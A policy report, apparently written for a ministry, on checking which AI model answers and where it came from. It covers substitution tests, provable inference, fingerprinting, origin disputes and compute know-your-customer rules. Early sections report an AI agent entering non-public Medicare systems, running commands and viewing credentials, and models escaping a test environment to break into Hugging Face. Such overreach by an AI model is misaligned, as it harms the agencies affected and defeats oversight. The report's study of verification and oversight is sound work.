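The model's task was to research public spending on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo reports in *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* that the model had trouble getting the data and took unauthorised steps. It reached non-public parts of a government system, ran commands, looked at internal files and login credentials, and saved files to the system. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model opened medical records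 or data on individual patients.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August and waited between 10 and 40 days, until 10 September, to tell the Australian government. It did so by writing to a publicly listed email address, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The public heard about the breach in late September from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

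OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had since learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

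The case counts both for and against OpenAI. It reported a breach it could probably have kept secret, but only after a delay during which Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could not check its own systems. Kwon's explanation would be more persuasive if the company had needed those weeks to discover whose portal it was. OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

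Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that reports no incidents has had none, has not searched thoroughly, or has kept quiet. Judging developers by the number of incidents they disclose would make candid developers look more dangerous than those that disclose less.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had to rebuild trust with the Australian people. Surveys can measure that kind of trust, but it is not the same as credibility. In August 2026 the polling company JWS Research found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted and 10% unsure. The poll measured feelings about AI in general, and people answered it before they could have heard about the Medicare breach. OpenAI learned of the breach that month, and it gave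 Australians a reason to be warier of the company.

If Australians now trust AI companies less, it may only be because they have read the news, not because the companies have become less careful since August. Some people will probably also think worse of developers that had nothing to do with the breach. A survey with a separate question about each company would be more useful to the ministry, but it would still measure reputation rather than conduct.

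### From promise to legal duty

OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, already turns some of what developers used to promise into legal duties. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

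California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the main duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

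A developer that ignored its own published policy used to risk only its reputation, but in California it now also risks a penalty. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was going through, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to train. They also added an exception for false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a developer can still be penalized for failing to follow its framework.

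Under this law, each developer writes its own framework and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, without breaking the law.

The law is also weak on verification. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law creates no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group is campaigning against using the law as a national model, but the text supports this objection. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but the section does not require them to let an auditor in.

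An early dispute shows how hard enforcement could be. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without those safeguards.

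OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test and had relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

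The dispute concerned a sentence OpenAI had written and an ability that only OpenAI had measured at length. A developer that writes its own rules can write them vaguely, intentionally or not, and then explain what they meant after releasing the model. OpenAI published its explanation in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, which seems reasonable to ask of any developer.

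SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, according to DLA Piper (2025), and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, but this triggered no duty to disclose. The Medicare breach would probably also have fallen outside the definition, since nobody was hurt.

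OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had opposed the state's first attempt at such a law, and did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. At the end of September, the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and other cybersecurity incidents. The announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), does not mention SB 53, so the investigation may not test the law.

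*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more favourable view. It presents SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence: companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The report accepts that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until it does, the law requires developers to make claims without ensuring that most of them are checked.

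### What documents leave out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. This is a serious weakness in a measure of credibility, because a dishonest developer can quickly copy an honest one's safety policy, and a scorer who has only the documents will give both the same mark. Getting a high score therefore resembles passing the lenient test in the ministry's calculation, which 80% of dishonest developers pass.

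Low scores are somewhat more informative than high ones, because a policy is easy to publish and a developer without one should be able to explain why. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no full safety framework, according to the index. China's system of state rules and standards relies less on voluntary publication, so the missing frameworks may reflect where these companies are based more than how carefully they work.

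Documents also contain little about security, which matters most to a buyer worried about infiltration. The institute could not assess what companies spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. SB 53 lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must keep the full text for five years, which could help an investigator but not a customer. Developers also send the state confidential reports on the risks of models they use internally.

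Scores also go out of date. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Fifteen days later, OpenAI's model was inside the Medicare portal. A grade published in July could not have reflected this, because OpenAI itself did not find out until August.

Nor can a developer's documents confirm that the ministry's reseller is running the model that the developer tested.

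## Experiments: tests of which model is answering and whose model it derives from

The ministry can test which model the reseller is running by putting the same questions to the reseller's service and the developer's own, then comparing the answers. Researchers use similar tests to find out whether a company built the model it released or adapted someone else's. The two questions are separate, because a reseller can run the model it advertises even if the developer lied about building it, or can substitute another model for one whose origin nobody disputes.

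### What unofficial resellers deliver

Model substitution means charging for one model and answering with another, usually a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for it among "shadow APIs". An API lets one program send requests to another, and a shadow API resells access to commercial models such as GPT-5 without documenting where that access comes from.

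The researchers, nearly all of them at the German security institute CISPA, started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. In 92 of these projects the code called a commercial language model, and 21 of the 92 used a shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, and repeated the search with each new address until they found no more. This gave them 17 services, used in 187 papers. Individuals who give no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17, and four of the services have since closed.

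Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 resellers, chosen because they were popular, publicly accessible and offered all the models of interest. They compared eight models at each reseller with the developers' own services. The worst result was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical exam questions, where it got 83.8% right through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The paper gives the largest gap as 47.21%, meaning percentage points. Customers of that reseller lost more than half of the correct answers. Other gaps were much smaller. On maths and science questions, one reseller's models scored on average only 2.6 points lower than the originals.

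To identify the models, the researchers used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a numerical profile and looks for the closest profile in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched the wrong model, and another three matched the right one only loosely. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. Two resellers also seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model.

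The bad answers and the failed identifications did not always coincide. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the medical questions fell by more than half, yet LLMmap identified the model correctly at all three resellers. A reseller could cause such a drop without swapping the model, for example by cutting its reasoning short, but the researchers could not establish the cause. LLMmap also matched one reseller's GPT-5-mini to the larger GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o-mini to the larger GPT-4o. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to substitute a larger model, so LLMmap may have misidentified these two.

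LLMmap was probably right about most of the 11 services it flagged. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six services they set up themselves, three running the advertised model and three running a different one. It wrongly flagged the first group 3% of the time and missed 5% of the swaps. At that rate, if all 24 services ran the advertised model, LLMmap would wrongly flag about one of them, far fewer than 11.

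The results are weak evidence about the ministry's reseller if it documents its suppliers, because the researchers excluded such companies. The researchers also do not extend their findings to the 14 shadow APIs they did not test. But the study shows that where testers get access to a model can change their results. On one standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a laboratory that tested it through a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is.

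### How an honest provider can fail a test

A careful provider is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of model substitution, concludes that tests using only software are fundamentally unreliable. Statistical comparisons of answers take many queries and miss subtle changes, such as quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it runs more cheaply. Testers can try to compare the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next word, but on real servers these vary slightly between runs of the same model, which can hide a swap.

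Honest providers also complicate these tests, because many add their own instructions to a customer's request, which changes the answers without changing the model. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by examining a model's use of tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, instead of what it writes. Many current models can call tools, and developers train them in when to do so. AgentProv records which tools a model chooses and compares the pattern with that of the genuine model.

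In tests on 630 pairs of models, it detected every substitution. When the provider had added instructions, it wrongly flagged 7% of honest services, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model, and 53% for another older test. Zhang and colleagues had used Model Equality Testing as a second check on the resellers. On their own six services, it wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of honest answers and missed about 19% of swaps. The gap between 5% and 67% suggests that some of the differences they found at real resellers could come from hidden instructions.

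Even with a false-alarm rate of 7%, most providers that fail a test can be honest if cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers swap their models and the other 950 only add instructions. A test with AgentProv's error rates would flag all 50 that swapped models, but also about 67 of the honest providers. The ministry should therefore ask its reseller for an explanation before it cancels the contract.

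A dishonest provider may also send anything that looks like a test question to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The ministry can make this harder by hiding test questions among real work and repeating them at random times. The repeats could also catch a reseller that changes models after passing.

### Sealed hardware and signed files

The 2025 study recommends using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot tamper with unnoticed. When the provider loads a model, the hardware computes a short code from the software and weights and signs it with a secret key that the chip maker built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the code with the one for the approved model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that running a model this way slows it only modestly, and *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern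 processors and some AI chips already have the necessary features. The customer must still trust the chip maker, and anyone who breaks the hardware's protection can forge the result.

If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can check the files directly. The publisher computes a checksum for each file and signs the list of checksums with a private key that only it holds. The ministry recomputes the checksums from its downloaded files, compares them with the list, and uses the publisher's public key to check the signature. Staff must get the public key from a trusted source separate from the files, because an attacker who can replace the files may also be able to replace a key stored with them.

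A signature on a model file shows who published the file and that it has not changed since, but not who trained the model. A company could download another developer's model, rename it and sign it with its own valid key. An infiltrated developer could sign weights that a spy has already poisoned. A signature also doesn't help when the model runs on the reseller's machines, because the ministry never sees the file that the reseller loads.

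### Provable inference

Provable inference is meant to close that gap without relying on a chip maker. Inference means running a finished model to get an answer, and in provable inference the provider attaches a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced that answer. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype the company developed with researchers from institutions including the Swiss university EPFL and MIT. Anthropic had previously promised to build a prototype of this kind, so outsiders can confirm that it kept this public commitment.

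FlashProve works in three steps:

1. The provider computes a commitment from the weights and publishes it. The commitment does not reveal the weights, but the provider cannot later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to.
2. For an answer that needs proof, the provider repeats the calculation with the committed weights and records the steps. It encodes the record in such a way that one false step would affect a large part of it, then builds a proof from randomly selected pieces.
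3. The customer runs a checking program on the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof. If the answer came from other weights, the check should fail.

Anthropic tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads the commitment once, as a 6.5 MB file. Each proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor running 24 threads. The ministry could check the proofs on its own computers without seeing the weights.

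Producing the proofs is much harder, taking about 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system called VerInf. It proves about 110 tokens per second on one chip. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report, as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

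The ministry could ask for proofs of a random 1% of the answers instead of all of them, which would take about as much extra computing as running the model once more. A reseller that swapped 500 of 10,000 answers would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection if it could not predict which answers the ministry would pick. The ministry could choose them after receiving the answers.

This arithmetic assumes that genuine answers pass, and FlashProve's biggest practical problem is that they may not. Ordinary services calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the results vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the machine handles at once. A proof requires the calculation to give exactly the same result every time, so FlashProve uses a version of the model that works only with whole numbers. It also assumes that the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, whereas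 many services choose partly at random.

*Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's choices. None matched at every token, which should not be surprising. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, cites Anthropic's finding that the whole-number model's top choice differed from the standard model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout.

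A provider could solve this by serving its customers the whole-number version, which differs slightly from the model it sells now. It could also use FlashProve's more lenient rule, which tolerates some deviation from the top choice but also gives a dishonest provider more room to cheat. By default, FlashProve checks only one generated token per request. Solberg points out that if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof will still pass as proof of a shorter reply.

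Other restrictions rule out most of the ministry's work for now. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a typical contractor's report contains. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a small part of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's design, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

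Solberg's system, Sable, makes different compromises.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
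| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Covers random choice of tokens | No | Yes |

The proving times are not directly comparable, because Sable's baseline is its own whole-number software, while FlashProve's is a widely used program for running models. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops, but they gradually reveal the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, so he recommends Sable for auditors of open-weight models. Sable's use of whole numbers makes the computation exact, but the resulting model agrees with the original's top choice at only 86.3% of positions.

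Both sets of figures come from the people who built the systems. Solberg gives an outside account of FlashProve, but he works for a company with a competing product and appears to rely on Anthropic's measurements. Anthropic has published its code, so other researchers can repeat the measurements. It also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is secure. Help Net Security notes that this proof has limits. The paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code are separate, and Anthropic does not promise that they agree. The fast checking program that customers would use has no formal proof, though it gave the same verdict as a slower, proven one on every test.

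FlashProve is not ready for the ministry to buy. It is an unmaintained research artifact, according to its code repository, and there are no current plans to use it at Anthropic or elsewhere, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design for commercial services that would fill some of its gaps by covering hidden instructions, tool calls and multi-turn conversations.

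A finished system would let the official settle her original question of whether the model her staff use is the one the testers examined. The testers would ask for proofs while they worked, and the ministry would later check the answers it receives against the same commitment. The developer could not secretly give testers a safer model than it gives customers. But the proofs would not reveal a secret loyalty already in the weights, because they don't show where the weights came from.

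### How fingerprints reveal a model's ancestry

A model fingerprint is a measurable trait that a model tends to keep when someone fine-tunes, compresses or renames it. Testers check whether a suspect model has the same trait as the model it may derive from. The comparison can provide some evidence of where the suspect model's weights came from.

Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them directly. They pick a feature that later training barely changes, such as the overall direction of a long list of weights, measure it in both models and calculate how similar the results are. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works well for lightly modified models but less well after a lot of further training or after someone has removed parts of the model. A copier can also reorder the model's internal nodes, which leaves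 its answers unchanged but disrupts a simple comparison, so some methods use features that do not depend on the order.

Testers can also give both models the same inputs and compare the patterns of activity inside them. This does not require the models' weights to correspond, but testers still need access to both models' internals.

If the suspect model is available only through an API, testers have to rely on its answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use multiple-choice questions. They ask the original model each question several times with the options in a different order. They keep the questions on which it confidently picks the same wrong option each time and few unrelated models make the same mistake. Then they ask the suspect these questions and count how often it picks the same wrong options. Scholars trace the descent of manuscripts in a similar way, since two copies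 with the same unusual errors probably have a common source.

The choice of questions makes a big difference. On 40 random questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent's answers on 32, and an unrelated model matched them on 21. On 40 questions chosen by Stemma, the numbers were 39 and 10. In a larger test on 770 pairs of models, Stemma recognised 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly linked 1% of unrelated ones. It recognised 93.5% of related pairs when the researchers ran models with various settings and instructions, as real services do.

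These figures assume that nobody is trying to evade the test, but a company that has secretly copied a model has good reason to. Stemma also requires the original model's scores for each option, so an outsider cannot easily use it to find out whether one closed model derives from another. The ministry could still have a laboratory compare its three suppliers' models with the most popular open-weight ones. If two of the suppliers' models turned out to share an ancestor, the ministry would know not to rely on them to check each other.

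An investigator who compares a suspect model with 100 unrelated models should expect about one false match even at a 1% error rate. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that tests many candidates together. It tests whether the closest candidate is closer to the suspect than chance would explain. If so, it adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test with the rest, until no candidate stands out. The user decides in advance what risk of missing an ancestor is acceptable. In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the procedure found both in 96% of cases, and its lists contained 2.1 models on average. The researchers used models with up to 3 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier models. The procedure can also find an ancestor only if it is among the candidates.

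### Why similar models may be unrelated

Tang and colleagues show that similarity scores can easily make unrelated models look related. They compared the internal activity of seven open-weight models, none of which derives from another. On a scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80. An earlier fingerprinting method treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, so it would not have classed any of these pairs as unrelated.

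The researchers then replaced the weights of all seven models with random numbers and measured again. The average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that training had made the models more alike. Developers train on much of the same public text and for similar tasks, so their models may learn to represent it in similar ways. In one case, a small Qwen model was more similar to a separately trained model than to its own fine-tuned version.

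Part of the problem is statistical, because the usual measure of similarity gives inflated scores when testers use few inputs and the models have many internal dimensions. Tang and colleagues got a score of 0.976 for two sets of random noise, and 0.001 after correcting the measure. The correction did not fix the comparison of real models, whose scores stayed high. Their own fingerprint is based on how each layer of a model changes the information it receives from the previous one, and they report that it separates model families better.

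Even if two models are related, this does not prove that one company copied the other. Both models may derive from a third that anyone is allowed to use, or the supposed original may be the copy. A developer may also have trained its model on another model's answers, which can make the two behave alike without sharing any weights. And many open-weight licences allow companies to adapt a model and sell the result. A developer that does this has done nothing wrong unless it broke the licence's conditions or claimed to have built the model from scratch.

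### Three disputes over origin

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the American start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model and said it was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The testing company Artificial Analysis could not reproduce his results with the published weights. Shumer then gave some testers access to a version on his own service. This version did better, but the testers could not tell what was running. Users who put questions to it found signs that at least some of the answers came from Anthropic's Claude.

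Shumer apologised for announcing the model too early. His partner Sahil Chaudhary, who had supplied the training data, later denied that they had passed off Claude as their own model and said that a mistake in the testing code had inflated some of the scores. The published weights could help to establish what Reflection derived from, but they could not show which model had answered on the private service. Proofs tied to those weights would have settled which model answered, but the technology did not exist.

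The dispute over Huawei's Pangu concerned only the weights. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's newly released Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It compared how widely the weights varied in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. Huawei replied that it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model, but that it had used some open-source code and followed the licences.

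The value of the 0.927 correlation as evidence depends on how often unrelated models score as high. Tang and colleagues' experiments concern a different measure, so they do not clear Huawei, but they are a good reason to ask for a comparison with unrelated models before believing the accusation. Huawei's denial was no easier to check. The company could have made a stronger case by letting independent experts see its training records.

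South Korea's dispute came closer to a resolution because a company opened its records. The government was funding several teams to develop a national AI model and expected them to build it from scratch. At the start of January 2026, the head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, accused one of the teams, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a model by China's Z.ai. He pointed to a similarity of 0.989 between the two models in certain weights that keep the signals inside a model at a manageable size.

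Developers normally start all of these weights at 1, and training often moves them only a little, so two unrelated models can get a very high score. To end the dispute that the fingerprint had started, Upstage needed evidence of how it had trained its model. It held a public session within days and showed records from its training, and its accuser apologised.

Attention then turned to Naver, another team in the programme, whose model processed images with a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged this and defended it as a reasonable use of available technology. Nobody disputed the component's origin after that, so officials only had to decide how much borrowing their rules allowed. Later that month, the government dropped Naver from the programme because its model did not meet the independence requirement.

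## Records: identity checks on compute customers, companies and staff

Upstage could end its dispute because it had kept records of its training. Others keep useful records too. If a developer rents its chips, the compute provider knows who paid, for how many chips and for how long. Some governments now keep registers of developers, and employers keep files on their staff. These records mostly help answer the official's question about who made the model, though some can also support or contradict a developer's account of how it did so.

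### Know your customer

US banks must identify their customers, including the owners of corporate customers, and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar know-your-customer (KYC) duty for companies that rent out computing power. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

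The full checks would apply only to very large customers, whether American or foreign. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. It could lower the threshold if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, or raise it if protection against AI's dangers improved.

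The scheme would work like this:

1. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing. It sets itself warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold.
2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, and lists of directors, senior managers and board members. It also collects the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it.
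3. The provider checks these details against government registries. It asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet it, and keeps watching for changes.
4. If the customer fits a high-risk profile set by the government, the provider reports it. Warning signs include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. The provider also keeps a record of whom it served and whom it refused.
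5. A new unit in the Department of Commerce receives the reports. It can investigate, fine providers that ignore the rules, and order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer.

The customer's stated purpose is the least reliable item in the file. A provider can see how many chips a customer has rented and how it wants them connected, which gives some indication of whether the customer is training or running a model. The provider usually cannot see the data or the code, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it impossible for them to see either.

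Egan and Heim cite the history of banking as a warning. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers split up large cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

### What a large training run looks like on a bill

Several laws draw their line at 10^26 computing operations. Suppose a developer rents chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second at their peak, and keeps them 40% busy on average. The run then takes:

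10^26 / (10^15 × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

With 30,000 chips, that is about 96 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to about $139 million.

If the threshold were also 10^26, the provider's warnings would come on day 48 and day 77. In practice, the provider would know about the customer before the first day, because renting 30,000 connected chips takes advance arrangement. Egan and Heim point out that chips are scarce enough that large customers request them in advance, and that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. They also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less than the threshold and the few frontier developers use at least that much.

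A developer that wanted to hide a training run could rent 7,500 chips from each of four providers. Each would see only a quarter of the run, so none would get even the first warning. Training would be slower, since it works best on chips with fast connections between them. Egan and Heim want providers to compare customer lists, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals only the names they have in common. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance.

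The bill could also help in disputes over a model's origin. If the ministry's developer says it trained its model from scratch on rented chips, the official can ask for written confirmation from the compute provider. A developer that rented 30,000 chip-days cannot have used them for a training run that needed 2.9 million. A bill large enough to cover the run is weaker evidence for the developer's claim, because the chips may have been used for something else. A surprisingly large bill isn't suspicious in itself, since Egan and Heim estimate that experiments and repeated attempts can bring the total to two to four times what the training run needed.

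None of this works for a developer that owns its chips. Google trains models in its own data centres, so it is both provider and customer. Egan and Heim left open whether to extend the scheme to in-house computing and thought doing so would probably require new legal authority. If it were extended, the company would be keeping records about itself, and outsiders would have little more reason to believe those records than its other documents.

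Small projects also go undetected. Even if fine-tuning took 1% of the computing used in the example run, it would need only about 300 chips for 96 days. Someone could use that much computing to put a secret loyalty into an open-weight model without coming close to triggering a warning. Egan and Heim accepted that their scheme would miss dangerous smaller models, because a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with reports.

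### The scheme in US policy

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted parts of the idea. It required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations, including who owned and held the resulting weights, how the developers protected them, and how the models did in safety tests. This duty fell on the developer, so it applied even to developers that owned their chips. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. This second duty applied from 10^20 operations a second, or 100,000 of the example chips, so the developer in the example would have had to report its training run but not its 30,000-chip cluster.

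The order also directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules for cloud companies. The department's January 2024 proposal would have made US providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It was wider than Egan and Heim's scheme because it covered foreign accounts of every size, but narrower because it excluded American ones. Egan and Heim had suggested light checks on everyone and thorough checks above the threshold.

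President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the developers' reporting duties. Commerce had not yet finalized the cloud rule. The proposed rule also rested on an order against foreign cyberattacks that Trump had signed in 2021, which the revocation left in place.

US policy then returned to cloud customers through export controls. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became major importers of the chips, and how Chinese companies that could not buy them rented time on them there. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in countries including Malaysia.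 The company is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre they know will provide "significant" computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

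"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The example chip scores 16,000 with 16-bit numbers, so the limit is about 750 chips. A cluster of that size would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than the ones Egan and Heim had in mind.

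The rule makes suppliers check their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip exporter should obtain and keep records of a data centre's own identity checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't provide these records, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a customer that trains models on behalf of a restricted company, so the restricted company can't legally avoid the rule by hiring a front firm in Singapore.

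It is less clear that the bureau had the power to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau had advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. When presenting the Senate version, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued that the bureau had "no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on US chips from abroad. The bureau now says that renting the chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its support for the bill, although the new rule has a stronger legal basis where it regulates the supply of the chips themselves.

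The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt, but it has not become law. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 and that the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not name the Act among them.

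The November rule also leaves a gap in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes its restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. Nobody exports a chip when a foreign company rents one inside the United States, so the rule does not seem to cover that customer, the main concern of the January 2024 proposal. It also does not cover an American developer with a hidden foreign backer, unless that backer counts as its parent.

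### Registers of developers

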